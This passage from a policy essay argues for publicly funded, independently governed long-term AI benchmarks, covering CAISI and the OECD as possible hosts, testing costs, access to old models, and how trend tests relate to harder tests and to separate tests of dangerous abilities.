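A private evaluator could start quickly, and Artificial Analysis already runs two indices. But Esposito and Zhang explain that private companies are likely to spend too little on good tests because they capture only a share, α, of the benefit to society. A company invests until the last dollar brings it a dollar of benefit, so if α is 20%, it stops when another dollar would still produce five dollars of benefit to society. Esposito and Zhang recommend protected pools of tasks, independent governance and steady public or partly public funding. Their case is especially strong for a trend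 test, since its future users cannot pay for it today.

The US government could run such a programme through CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Costa, CAISI has already evaluated models with IRT, a fixed harness, controlled token budgets and unpublished tasks. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* recommends that Congress fund published evaluations there. CAISI would have the authority to protect the tasks, but a government can easily cut such work, as NAEP's experience shows.

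The OECD would depend less on one government's budget. An early volume of its project describes the aim as a "PISA for AI", with a baseline for long-term monitoring of AI. The OECD planned a workshop on new tests for 2026 and the first development work for 2027. It may be too slow to run the trend test alone, because the ratings in its first set of indicators dated from November 2024 and the first update was planned for 2026. It could instead own the framework and the reporting rules, and pay technical organisations to write the tasks and run the models.

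Whoever runs the programme should not let developers pay for individual results. Developers could pay a flat fee into a common fund, but should have no vote on the tasks or the rules for breaks. Costa's audit gives a reason to involve more than one testing organisation. Of the 71 quantitative results he collected, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so one mistake in METR's methods could affect most of the evidence. Such mistakes would be easier to find if a second team repeated part of each bridge run.

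A government could afford to run the tests. Epoch AI allows up to $300 per problem in its Erdős benchmark. At that limit, 200 tasks would cost up to $60,000 per model, and testing 24 reference models would cost up to $1.4 million per form. If the models' stored results on the old form are still valid, the bridge run only has to include the new form. Most old models would cost far less because they use fewer tokens. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on a single benchmark such as ARC-AGI. Writing and checking 200 hard tasks every year or so would probably cost more than running them.

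Access to old commercial models is harder to secure. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that companies may retire or update models without notice. Before testing a commercial model, the programme should therefore sign an agreement that requires the company to keep that exact version available for bridge runs for a fixed number of years. The company would not have to hand over the model's files. Governments could include the same condition in their contracts for AI services. Open-weight models should still make up most of the reference set, because a company can break an agreement or go out of business.

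### Would harder tests be a better use of the money?

Some researchers would rather spend the money on tests that models fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that a benchmark is useless if the best model scores 80% at launch, and recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. It cites Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, who suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold.

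They are right that evaluators learn nothing about the best models from a trend test without hard tasks. But a series of benchmarks that all start near zero can't show how far AI has come, because the older models' scores of zero don't show how much harder each benchmark is than the last. The easier bands prevent this problem. They are also easy to make, because many people can write such tasks and evaluators can check their difficulty by running stored models on them.

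If there is money for only one test, it should go to the harder one, which should include some easier tasks. Evaluators should also run a few stored models on both that test and its predecessor. This would preserve a rough trend for a small extra cost, though without the secrecy and careful bridge runs of a full programme.

### Would a fixed test miss new dangers?

A trend test measures only the abilities its designers thought of, so it will miss new ones. A framework written in 2021 might have covered question answering and short programs but not breaking into computer systems over many hours. Its trend line could have been accurate and still given no warning of that ability. The main test is partly meant to find such abilities, so its managers should be free to add tasks immediately without worrying about comparability.

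Dangerous abilities also need separate tests with their own secrecy rules. Officials deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon need to know what it can do with the best available tools, not how it compares with five-year-old models in an old harness. A steady trend line could do harm if it reassured them. Every trend report should therefore list the abilities the test leaves out.

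When a new ability turns out to matter, the programme can start a separate trend line for it and run the stored models on the new tasks. A test of long computer intrusions introduced in 2028 could then show at least roughly how much models had improved since 2025.
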